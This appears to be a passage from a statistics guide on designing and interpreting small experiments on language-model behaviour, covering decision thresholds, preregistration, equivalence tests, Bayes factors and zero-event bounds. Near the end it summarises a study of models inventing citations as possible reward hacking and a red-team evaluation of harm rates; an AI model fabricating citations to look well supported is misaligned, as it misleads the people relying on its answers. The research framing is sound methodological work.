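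One of Frewer's examples, which is close to her screen, has 20 patients, a lower reference value of 10% and a target of 25%. If the true response rate is 25%, the verdict is go 77% of the time, consider 13% and stop 9%. If the true rate is 10%, the figures are 13%, 19% and 68%. These figures match the binomial probabilities for a rule where four or more responses mean go and two or fewer mean stop. The same thresholds would apply with AstraZeneca's risks and her own target of 30%, so only a count of three would be undecided.

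Frewer calls a design unacceptable if the probability of landing in the consider zone is 30% or more at either reference value. In the cancer example, a conventional power calculation produced a trial with a 37% chance of ending there at the lower value. *BOP2-DC* (2021), which describes a method for designing trials of this kind, calls the larger of the two probabilities the "false consider rate". The researcher's false consider rate is 28%, just under Frewer's limit. It does not include the 42% chance of landing in the consider zone at a true rate of 20%, which is reasonable because 20% is her borderline and an undecided verdict is correct there.

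In a large study, both conditions can hold at once. With 100 trials and her 5% limits, any count from 16 to 22 is significantly above a 10% rate and significantly below a 30% rate. Lalonde and Frewer treat this as a stop. Abellan and colleagues note that a team might prefer to continue, or to label the result separately so that nobody mistakes it for an inconclusive one. A stop makes sense for the researcher, since the effect is real but smaller than the smallest one she cares about.

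### Whether an undecided zone saves trials

People often recommend the consider zone as a way to run smaller trials. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a cancer trial with the same reference values as Frewer's. The zone allowed a considerably smaller sample than a plain choice between go and no-go, but it raised the risk of reaching the wrong final conclusion.

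Wilson and colleagues explain why the saving is mostly an illusion. Their example is a pilot trial that has to tell a 50% rate of adherence to treatment from a 70% rate, with at most 5% false go and 10% false stop decisions. Under an earlier three-outcome method by Sargent and colleagues, a "pause" zone cuts the required sample from just over 50 participants to 42. But that method counts only the mistakes that people make immediately. A trial that lands in the pause zone still ends in a go or a stop, and some of those later decisions will be wrong. If η is the probability of deciding wrongly after a pause, the full false-go rate is

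false-go rate = P(immediate go) + η × P(pause)

with both probabilities taken at the lower value. The false-stop rate has the same form at the higher value. When η is one half, which amounts to tossing a coin, the most efficient three-outcome design turns out to have no pause zone at all. To save about 20% of the sample, the team would have to decide correctly after a pause 80% of the time. If they assume this and are in fact only guessing, their error rates come out at 9.4% and 18.8%, nearly double what they planned.

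In the 20-trial screen, too, if the researcher settles undecided results by a coin toss, her false successes rise from 4% to 18% and her false kills from 4% to 14%. A single threshold, with success at four or more and a kill at three or fewer, would give lower rates of both, 13% and 11%. The undecided zone is worth having only if she can resolve it correctly more than about two thirds of the time.

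She plans to run the 40-per-arm comparison if the screen is undecided. If she uses the z-test there and kills the idea unless it shows a significant rise, the overall false success rate is about 5% and the false kill rate about 11%. When the prompt has no effect, this plan takes about 42 trials on average. A single screen of 41 trials, with success at eight or more and a kill otherwise, would keep both error rates just below 5%. However, the two-step plan's comparison measures the old prompt afresh instead of relying on the recorded 10%.

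Wilson and colleagues nonetheless see good reasons to use a third outcome, since other information may bear on the decision and several people may have a say in it. They cite Sargent and colleagues' observation that decision-makers override borderline verdicts anyway, so a formal zone for them describes what happens more accurately. The zone must be wide enough to catch borderline cases, which takes a larger sample. If the true adherence rate is 60%, halfway between the two reference values, limiting firm verdicts to 40% of trials takes 98 participants instead of 52.

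A pause can also give a team time to improve the treatment or the trial, but planning for this takes many participants. If the team knows in advance that its adjustment will add 12.5 points to the adherence rate, the pilot needs 275 participants. If the adjustment is a new idea, the paper suggests a second pilot. Similarly, a researcher who rewords her prompt after seeing three in 20 needs a new screen, because the new wording has its own unknown rate. The new wording also adds another chance of a false success.

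The researcher should write down in advance what will settle a result that falls between the success and kill thresholds. In AstraZeneca's framework, this can be a second outcome, which the team uses only if the main one gives no clear go or stop.

### Requiring several conditions at once

Researchers often add conditions to a success criterion to make it more convincing, but this can reduce power. Suppose a researcher will claim success only if the new prompt produces five or more occurrences in each of two models, with 20 trials per model. If the true rate is 30% in both, each model has a 76% chance of reaching that threshold. If the results are independent, the chance that both reach it is only 58%, and with a third such model the chance that all three do is 44%. The loss is smaller when the conditions tend to succeed or fail together, but the combined power can never exceed that of the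 weakest condition.

The kill rule needs the same care, because stopping as soon as either model gives two or fewer raises the false kill rate from 3.5% to about 7%.

She could restore the power by lowering each success threshold to four, which gives 80% for two models, but this makes a false claim more likely. She is now claiming that the effect occurs in both models, which is false even if it occurs in one. In that case she would wrongly claim success 12% of the time, compared with 3% under the original threshold. If the effect occurs in neither model, both screens would reach four less than 2% of the time. The sound remedy is to run more trials. With 27 per model and a threshold of six, each screen has 86% power and the pair has about 75%.

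Extra conditions can still be worthwhile if they rule out a misleading success. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of models that complete computer-aided design programs, required a claim to meet minimum competence scores as well as pass a significance test, and a result in the opposite direction could veto the claim. The researchers checked the power of their replication before computing any p-value or the direction of any effect, so the check could not tempt them to adjust the rule.

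A rule that accepts either of two measures is easier to pass. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested whether a small language model's internal state after reading a description carries information about the name of the object. He required a causal test to succeed, along with at least one of two ways of reading the state. One of the two stayed near chance, but the other worked, so the hypothesis passed in all nine combinations of model and description type. If he had required all three to succeed, the hypothesis might have failed because of one weak measure.

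With several conditions, the preregistration has to assign a verdict to every combination of results. Two outcomes that can each be go, consider or stop give nine combinations. Some are mixed, such as consider on one outcome and stop on the other, and researchers who decide these after seeing the data can easily choose the verdict that suits them. For his second hypothesis, Cárdenas Piepereit ran two tests on each model and drew up a table with a verdict for each of the four possible pairs of results. The verdict was "inconclusive" if neither test was significant.

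### What a preregistration has to fix

Success and kill thresholds are useful only if the conditions under which they apply are also fixed before the run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a template for fixing those conditions.

| Field | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, with the API version and access date, or the checkpoint hash and any compression of the weights for an open model |
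| Prompts | The full text of every system message, instruction and example, word for word |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and related settings, random seeds, token limits, timeouts and number of retries |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals and to malformed or filtered responses |
| Judge model | If a model scores the responses: its version, its prompt and the handling of refusals and disagreements |
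| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher has already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis |
| Decision rule | The main outcome, the test and the threshold |

The model version matters in the running example because the screen relies on a known rate of 10%. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. If an update has moved the old prompt's rate to 15%, a useless new prompt will reach five occurrences 17% of the time instead of 4%. Switching to a more lenient judge model could have the same effect. It is useful to record a fingerprint of the server that produced the scores, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does for each result in its main table.

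If the model refuses to answer in two of the 20 trials and the researcher drops them, she applies a success threshold calculated for 20 trials to only 18, and power falls from 76% to 67%. She could instead run extra trials until she has 20 scored responses, or count a refusal as a trial without the behaviour. Either is defensible if she chooses it before the run, when she can't yet know which choice would raise her count from four to five.

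A preregistration can also set conditions that the experimental setup must meet. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, one model failed a short preliminary check in the first format the researchers tried. It passed the format threshold in a second format, but the researchers' token counts then disagreed with the server's, so their preregistration required them to stop.

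The pilot history is the field researchers are most likely to leave out. Vaccaro accepts that trying fifteen wordings before registering one can be legitimate, but warns that the chosen wording may be the one that happened to produce the expected pattern. If our researcher picks the best of fifteen wordings and tests it on 20 fresh trials, her false success rate for that wording is still 4%, but it rises if she counts the pilot trials towards the result or repeats the fresh test until it succeeds. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* kept piloting and testing separate by setting all its thresholds on 100 development questions before any run on the held-out test questions.

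Vaccaro also allows for staged plans, in which pilot results change the design by a rule written in advance, such as making the items harder if accuracy exceeds 90%. Researchers can also write their conclusions in advance. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) specified beforehand how the claim would be worded for each possible outcome and what the researchers would do if a criterion failed. Three criteria failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

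Vaccaro argues that low cost is a reason to preregister, because researchers can try many set-ups until one works and report only that one. This answers Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In Vaccaro's simulation of 2,430 reasonable set-ups, the measured effect ranged from negative to stronger than in people. The argument is persuasive for claims that others will rely on, but for a private 20-trial screen, a page with the thresholds and the seven fields is probably enough.

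### A public registry or a local file

Vaccaro recommends a public registry such as OSF Registries and asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun. In several preprints from 2026, researchers instead write the plan to a local file and compute its hash, usually with SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a different string.

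A hash can show that two copies of a file are identical, but not when the file was written. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions. Its researchers replaced the author line in six of their 15 preregistration documents for anonymous review, and those six no longer matched their hashes. The researchers say the evidence for the order of events is in the dates at the top of the documents, not in the hashes, but those dates are self-reported.

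Some local records give times to the second. In *How far does a hash-only sender go?* (2026), a study of compressing short text messages, the log shows that the plan was committed at 13:43:08 and the run started at 13:43:47. The paper describes these times as local records, not an independent timestamp. Anyone can change the clock on their own computer or the date of a commit, so this caution is justified. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the repository with the freeze time is also private, so a reader who obtains the plan can check it against the published hash but cannot verify the date.

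A registry adds a date from an organisation with no stake in the result. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used both a registry and file hashes. It registered its protocol on OSF in two parts, one before the pilot and one before the main data, and the protocol listed the hash of every frozen file. OSF dated both registrations but kept them private until the paper appeared, so researchers who worry about others copying their ideas can still use a registry.

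Neither method proves that the researcher had not already seen the data, or that she made only one prediction. She could run the screen on Monday and register her prediction on Tuesday. With local files, she could also hash ten plans and publish only the one that came true. This is riskier with a registry, because each registration leaves an entry that others may find. Registered plans that never led to a result are informative because they help show how many predictions were made, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists one of its own as "not run".

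The value of a local record depends partly on how researchers use it. For *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers replaced their first criterion after three early runs suggested a better one, and they sealed the new version only after reading the results table. Their own log shows this, and they do not call the test preregistered. The prediction in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* had only a local timestamp, but it failed, and researchers have little reason to backdate a wrong prediction. A local record is therefore weakest when every prediction in it succeeded.

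For her screen, the researcher can get most of the benefit with almost no effort by posting a hash of her plan before the run in a public place where a third party records the date. She can keep the plan private until she publishes it, then use the hash to show that it existed by that date.

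## When does a non-significant result show that an effect is absent or small?

Suppose the researcher has run her comparison with 40 trials per arm. The old prompt produced the behaviour in four trials, in line with its known rate of 10%. Whether the new prompt produced it in four trials or eight, the result would not differ significantly from the old prompt's, so she could not reject the hypothesis of no effect.

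With four occurrences, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points. This excludes the 20-point rise she cares about, so she can claim a null finding. With eight, the interval runs from about −6 to +26 and includes both zero and 20, so the result is inconclusive.

### Intervals for a difference between two small counts

These intervals combine a Wilson interval for each arm, which suits small counts. If p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates under the old and new prompts, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits for each, the interval for the increase runs from

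(p₂ − p₁) − √[(p₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p₁)²]

to

(p₂ − p₁) + √[(u₂ − p₂)² + (p₁ − l₁)²]

The Wilson limits are 4.0% and 23.1% for four in 40, and 10.5% and 34.8% for eight in 40. The upper limit for the difference between the two rates is therefore 10 + √(14.8² + 6.0²), or about 26 percentage points.

| Occurrences in 40 (old, new) | Normal approximation | Combined Wilson intervals | Bayesian, all rates equally likely |
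|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | −13 to +13 | −14 to +14 | −14 to +14 |
| 4 and 8 | −5 to +25 | −6 to +26 | −6 to +25 |
| 1 and 1 | −7 to +7 | −11 to +11 | −9 to +9 |

The interval method makes little difference to her two results, but it matters more for rarer behaviours. With one occurrence in each arm, a researcher whose smallest effect of interest is 10 points could claim a null finding from the normal or Bayesian interval, but not from the combined Wilson interval. She should therefore name the method in the preregistration.

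All three methods assume independent trials. In the earlier example, with eight false statements and five responses to each, the 40 responses in each arm would be equivalent to only about 13 independent trials, and the interval for four against four would widen to roughly −27 to +27 points. A researcher who ignored the clustering of responses by statement would claim a null finding from data that cannot exclude a 20-point rise.

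### The equivalence test

An equivalence test turns this use of the interval into a formal test. The most common version uses two one-sided tests. Its standard reference is a 1987 paper by Donald Schuirmann, who wanted to decide whether two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts. *Equivalence Tests* (2017), by Daniël Lakens, is a practical primer for psychologists.

The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change she would treat as negligible, here 20 points in either direction. An ordinary test checks the data against the hypothesis that there is no effect, whereas an equivalence test checks them against the hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as the margin. Because the effect could be a rise or a fall, she tests two hypotheses, a rise of at least 20 points and a fall of at least 20 points. If she rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level, she concludes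 that the change is smaller than 20 points.

With four occurrences in each arm, the observed difference is zero and its standard error is 6.7 points. Each margin is 20/6.7, or about 3.0, standard errors away, so both tests reject, with p-values of about 0.001. With eight occurrences under the new prompt, the difference is 10 points and the standard error is 7.9. She can still rule out a fall of 20 points or more. But the observed rise is only 1.3 standard errors below the upper margin, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, so she can't claim equivalence.

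She gets the same answer by checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely inside the margins. The level is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. This does not raise the error rate to 10%, because the true change cannot be both a rise and a fall of 20 points, so at most one test can wrongly reject. The 90% intervals for her two results, again from combined Wilson intervals, are about −12 to +12 points and −3 to +23 points.

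For some results, the conclusion depends on whether she uses a 90% or a 95% interval. If the new prompt produces six occurrences against four, the 90% interval for the increase ends at about 18 points and the 95% interval ends just above 20. With two occurrences in the 20-trial screen, the exact 95% interval reaches 32%, but the exact 90% interval ends at 28%, below the 30% rate she wants to rule out. She can defend either the 90% interval or the stricter 95% interval, but she has to choose before the run.

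If she cares only about a rise, she needs only the test against a rise. Researchers call this one-sided test a non-inferiority test when they use it to show that something is not worse than an alternative by more than the margin.

With 40 trials per arm, she can work out how often each verdict would occur by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of counts that lead to it. The table uses the z-test to judge significance and the 90% interval to judge whether a result is a null finding.

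| True rate under the new prompt (old prompt: 10%) | Significant | Null finding | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| 20% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 30% | 63% | 5% | 32% |

When the true rate is 20%, she would report a null finding in about a third of experiments even though the prompt doubles the rate. Those reports would be correct, because she claims only that the rise is smaller than 20 points. She should always state that margin with the finding, because "the new prompt has no effect" would be false here, and no finite sample could establish it.

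### Justifying the margin

A null finding is persuasive only if its margin is well justified. If the researcher saw the interval of −6 to +26 and then decided that rises below 27 points don't matter, she could turn her inconclusive result into a null finding without any new data. She should therefore set the margin before the run and explain which decision it is based on.

Her margin of 20 points is wide for a behaviour with a base rate of 10%, because it would treat an increase from 10% to 29% as negligible. That may be acceptable if she is looking for a strong effect to study further. It would not be if she were checking that a prompt is safe to release, where a rise of two or three points could affect many users. The same data can support a null finding for the first purpose but be inconclusive for the second, because with four occurrences in each arm the interval does not exclude a rise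 of 10 points.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* used a preregistered margin to compare harnesses. A harness is everything around a fixed model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the code that reads its answers. The study tested the claim that a simple baseline, with the model's reasoning mode switched off, is no more than five percentage points less accurate than harnesses produced by an automated search. The claim holds if the whole interval for the difference (baseline minus searched harness) lies above −5, fails if the whole interval lies below −5, and is inconclusive otherwise.

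In one comparison the baseline scored 0.8 points lower than the harness, with an interval from −5.1 to +3.5. The estimate was small and the interval included zero, but this did not justify a claim of "no difference". The verdict was inconclusive because the lower end of the interval missed the margin by 0.1 points. Seven of the 12 such comparisons in that part of the study met the criterion. In four of those seven, however, the search had returned its starting point, which was identical to the baseline, so the difference was zero by construction. These four results are no evidence about what a successful search can add.

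The same study has non-significant results for which the researchers set no margin, and some are much more informative than others. For a 14-billion-parameter model, two searched harnesses beat the best fixed answer by 0.1 and 0.6 points, with intervals of −1.6 to +1.7 and −0.9 to +2.0. The paper notes that these results do not show equality and leave room for an advantage of about two points. Both intervals would still fit within the five-point margin used elsewhere in the study. Another comparison examined how much an unbalanced search set changed results on two tasks, and found a difference of −1.0 points with an interval of −16.2 to +14.2. That estimate is also close to zero, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

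### How many trials a null finding needs

If the true difference is zero, a standard approximation for the number of trials per arm that gives an equivalence test 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the behaviour rate in both arms. The 1.645 corresponds to one-sided tests at the 5% level. The 1.282 is larger than the 0.84 in the formula for detecting an effect because both tests have to succeed.

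With a rate of 10% and a margin of 20 points, the formula gives 39 trials per arm. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would take 62 per arm, so in the researcher's example, showing equivalence takes fewer trials than detecting the rise. This is partly because rates near zero vary less by chance. At a base rate of 50%, showing equivalence within 20 points takes 108 trials per arm, more than the 93 needed to detect a 20-point rise.

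Showing equivalence requires a much larger sample if the true effect is small but not zero, or if the margin is smaller than the effect the researcher hoped to find.

| True rates (old, new) | What she wants to show | Trials per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | The rate changes | 62 |
| 10%, 10% | The change is under 20 points | 39 |
| 10%, 15% | The change is under 20 points | 60 |
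| 10%, 20% | The change is under 20 points | 155 |
| 10%, 10% | The change is under 10 points | 155 |
| 10%, 10% | The change is under 5 points | 617 |

The last two rows describe a common situation, in which a researcher plans enough trials to detect the large effect she expects but would still care about a much smaller one. If she expects a 20-point rise and would care about a 10-point rise, 62 trials per arm are enough to detect the rise she expects, but far too few to support a null finding if she is wrong. If she plans only for detection, a non-significant result is likely to be uninformative.

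Adequate precision can be even harder to reach when each observation is a full run of an expensive procedure. In the final part of *What Does a Harness Repair?*, each observation was a whole automated search, and results varied considerably between searches. The pilot showed that even five searches per condition would not give the precision the researchers wanted. They ran five anyway and described their conclusions about the search procedure as indicative.

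### Bayes factors for no effect

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The Bayes factor for no effect is

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

A Bayes factor of 6 means the data are six times as probable if the prompt has no effect as if it has one. If the researcher thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, she should now put the probability of no effect at 6/7, or 86%. A Bayes factor of 1 means the data are equally probable under both hypotheses. By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.

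To calculate it, she has to specify what she means by "an effect". The simplest choice is to let the two arms have separate rates and treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each. Every count from 0 to 40 is then equally likely in each arm, so any particular pair of counts has probability (1/41)². Under no effect, both arms share one unknown rate, and every total from 0 to 80 has probability 1/81. For a occurrences in one arm and b in the other, this gives

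BF₀₁ = (41² / 81) × C(40, a) × C(40, b) / C(80, a + b)

The fraction with the C terms is the probability that chance alone would divide the total in exactly this way. Fisher's exact test sums probabilities of this kind to get its p-value. For four and four, this probability is 0.288, so the Bayes factor is 20.75 × 0.288, or about 6.0. For four and eight, it is 0.117, and the Bayes factor is about 2.4.

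The second figure should make her suspicious, because the data appear to favour no effect even though eight occurrences is twice as many as four. This happens because of the alternative she chose. If every rate is equally likely in each arm, differences of 30 or 40 points are common, so a difference of 10 counts as surprisingly small. But she never believed that this prompt change was likely to move the rate by 40 points.

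The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions about the size of the rise. In the first three rows, the old prompt's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

| What "an effect" means | Bayes factor for no effect, 4 and 4 | Bayes factor for no effect, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of exactly 20 points | 51 | 1.2 |
| A rise anywhere from 0 to 20 points | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| A rise anywhere from 0 to 50 points | 6.0 | 1.4 |
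| Two separate rates, each anywhere from 0% to 100% | 6.0 | 2.4 |

With four occurrences in each arm, the evidence for no effect ranges from weak to very strong, depending on the effect size assumed. The data are strong evidence against a rise of exactly 20 points but weak evidence against a rise somewhere between 0 and 20, because a rise of two or three points would produce almost the same counts as no rise. With four occurrences in one arm and eight in the other, the Bayes factor stays close to 1 under every assumption, and it slightly favours an effect in the second row, so this result is uninformative.

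A very vague alternative hypothesis tends to favour the conclusion of no effect, because it spreads its predictions over many large differences that did not occur. A researcher who wants a null finding could get one by choosing a vague enough alternative, just as she could with a wide enough margin. Researchers should therefore preregister the prior (the assumption about which effects are plausible) and show how the answer changes under one or two other priors.

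The Bayes factor and the equivalence test also test different things. In the second row, four and four gives a Bayes factor of only 2.4, below the usual threshold for moderate evidence, even though the equivalence test easily excludes a 20-point change. Both results are correct because the data show that any rise is smaller than 20 points but can't distinguish a small rise from none. The equivalence test is more useful to her because her decision depends on whether the rise reaches 20 points. A Bayesian can address this by calculating the probability that the rise is below 20 points. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, that probability is above 99% for four and four and about 91% for four and eight.

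When a theory predicts exactly zero effect, the Bayes factor is more relevant, but evidence for an exact zero builds up slowly. If the researcher ran 160 trials per arm and saw 16 occurrences in each, the Bayes factor in the last row would rise only from 6 to about 12.

### Planned power and observed power

Once the data exist, the confidence interval is more informative than the power calculation. Researchers often defend a non-significant result by arguing that a study with 80% power would probably have found the effect, so the effect is probably absent. That argument is reasonable as a rough guide before the run.

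The researcher's comparison had 61% power to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. That figure is the same whether she sees four occurrences or eight under the new prompt, so she cannot use it to decide which result is a null finding. The problem remains when planned power is higher. With 62 trials per arm and 80% power, she might see six occurrences under the old prompt and 13 under the new one. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +24 percentage points, which includes the 20-point rise she designed the study to find.

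"Observed power", which is calculated after the run from the observed effect, adds nothing to the p-value. Statistical software makes it easy to calculate, and people use it to judge whether a non-significant result is trustworthy. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey explained in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that, for a given test, observed power depends only on the p-value. In a two-sided z-test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value to less. Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, whatever the sample size.

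Observed power can mislead, as her two results show. For four and eight, the p-value is about 0.21 and the observed power is about 24%. For four and four, the p-value is 1 and the observed power is 5%, the lowest possible value. If she trusted a null more when its observed power was higher, she would trust the inconclusive result more than the one that excludes a 20-point rise.

A power calculation done after the run can still be legitimate if it uses the effect size fixed beforehand. This is useful when the study was smaller than planned.

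### A study that raised its power after a null result

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) had this problem. The study examined whether models invent citations because their training rewards answers that look well supported. It followed models through post-training, the stages that turn a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Over those stages, the estimated share of responses with at least one invented citation rose from about 5% to 57% on questions about obscure but real sources.

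Naboulsi preregistered a more specific prediction, that the rise would be steeper for obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the right answer, than for well-known ones. The plan covered 23 checkpoints (saved versions of models at different stages), which gave 97.5% power to detect the registered effect size, above the required minimum of 80%. Only 12 checkpoints ran. The odds of an invented citation rose 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure sources as for well-known ones. The 95% interval, from 0.98 to 1.21, includes 1, so the result was not significant.

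After seeing this null result, Naboulsi noticed the missing checkpoints and recalculated power for the 12 that had run. At the preregistered effect size, power was 73%. The prediction was one of five tests in a group, and the correction for multiple tests can require a p-value as low as 0.01. At that threshold, power was only 54%. The paper calls the null result "uninformative" and does not report power at the observed effect size because that would be circular. It also notes that low power is not evidence for the prediction, which remained unsupported.

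The interval leads to the same conclusion more directly, without the 73% figure. At its upper limit, the odds rise 1.21 times as fast at each stage, which compounds to a factor of about 1.8 over the three steps from base model to finished assistant. A reader who considers that large enough to matter cannot treat the result as a null finding.

Naboulsi then added three checkpoints from the original list, under a rule that depended on power and not on the result. This raised power to 83%, or 69% at the strictest threshold. The new estimate was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. The paper now treats the null result as evidence against a steeper rise for obscure sources, but describes the interval as more useful because it allows a positive difference of only one or two percent in the odds per stage.

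I would put nearly all the weight on that interval.

Passing the 80% power requirement gave much less support for a null finding. Each power figure comes from 200 simulations, so the 83% has a margin of error from 77% to 88%. If the 15 checkpoints had given an estimate of 1.05 with the same precision, the interval would have reached about 1.14. Power would still have been 83%, but the result would have been much harder to read as a null finding.

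The main statistical model allows the overall rate of invented citations to differ between checkpoints, but assumes that the gap between obscure and well-known sources changes with training in the same way for all of them. If that change differs between checkpoints, the interval is too narrow to support a claim about other models. The 15 checkpoints also come from only four model families, so the null finding is most secure for those families.

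Two smaller results in the same study are inconclusive for the same reason as the four-against-eight comparison. Naboulsi checked by hand whether the language model that judged the citations had become less accurate during the run. Its accuracy was 86% on 71 early citations and 73% on 30 later ones. The difference was not significant, but the interval for the drop ran from −5 to +30 points, and the paper says the sample is far too small to settle the question. In a separate analysis of the effect of asking for citations within one part of the run, the estimated odds ratio was 9.1, with an interval from below one thousandth to above one billion. The p-value was large because the statistical model could not estimate the effect.

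## What can be concluded when the behaviour never appears?

Suppose the behaviour appears in none of the researcher's 20 trials. Her estimate of the rate is 0%, but she can't conclude that the model never does it, because a behaviour with a true rate of 5% would fail to appear in about 36% of 20-trial experiments. She can, however, calculate the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases in 20 trials.

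### The exact bound and the rule of three

If the true rate is p, each trial has probability 1 − p of not showing the behaviour, and n independent trials all fail to show it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the behaviour never appears in 20 trials, the upper bound on its true rate is 13.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 20-trial screens would show no instances, so the researcher can reject any rate above 13.9% at the 5% level.

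The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 patients, where 3/n exceeds the exact bound by less than half a percentage point.

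| Trials, all without the behaviour | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. The researcher should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before the run.

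Five trials without the behaviour may be a reason to stop, but they don't rule out the 30% rate she hoped for. She can rule out that rate if the behaviour never appears in a screen of 20 trials, which gives her a null finding on a 20-point rise from 10%. This result is weak evidence that the new prompt suppresses the behaviour, because about 12% of such screens would show no cases even if the rate had stayed at 10%.

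In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do while carrying out administrative tasks, one model did no damage in eight runs on each of several tasks. The study labels these tasks "no damage observed" and gives each an interval of 0 to 36.9% for the damage rate. The same model did damage in four of 16 runs on another task. If its true rate on that task is 25%, a set of eight runs would show no damage about 10% of the time.

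### Why the bound is a poor estimate

The bound is pessimistic by design, so using it in a further calculation can mislead. *The First Positive* applies the rule of three to a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. Only 1.7% of positive results are genuine if the false positive rate is at its upper limit of 3 in 13,000, but all of them are genuine if the rate is zero.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose the researcher scores the same 20 trials for three behaviours and sees none of them. Adding the three 14% bounds gives an upper bound of 42% on the chance that a response shows at least one of the behaviours. But none of the 20 responses showed any of them, so calculating the bound on that chance directly still gives 14%.

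*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis that uses everything already known about the rate. It argues that vague priors can give conflicting results. After 20 trials without the behaviour, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 2.4%. The researcher could base a prior on her long records for the old prompt, but she would have to justify how far they apply to the new one.

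### How much a clean result should change one's mind

To decide between two particular rates, she can compare how probable the empty run is under each. If p₁ is the higher rate and p₀ the lower one, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

When each hypothesis specifies a single rate, this ratio is the inverse of the Bayes factor for no effect. For rates of 30% and 10% and 20 trials, it is 0.0066, so a run without the behaviour is about 150 times as probable at 10% as at 30%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is 0.90, so the same result hardly helps her choose between them.

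In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur considers a safety test of 520 harmful prompts, the number in the public benchmark AdvBench. She asks what a clean result would imply about whether a model's harm rate is at a given level or half that level.

| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
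| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 |

At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts would produce about five harmful responses on average, so seeing none would be surprising. At 0.1%, they would produce at least one about half the time at most, and a clean result is the most likely outcome whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Someone who began by thinking rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should lower the probability of 1% to 7% after a clean result. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one should fall only to 44%. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit changes the odds by a factor of two. The clean result provides 3.78 bits in the first case and 0.375 in the second.

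If the behaviour is ten times rarer, reaching the same likelihood ratio takes about ten times as many prompts. A tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The shift needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds are even beforehand, Kaur requires a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

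In the abstract, she describes a clean result as stronger evidence than a single failure when harm is fairly common, which is easy to misread. When the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful response in 520 also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. A clean result favours it more strongly. She acknowledges in her discussion of the figures that the evidence from a single failure changes direction in this way. A single failure would still refute a claim that the model never produces the output, which no number of clean trials can prove.

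### Better trials instead of more trials

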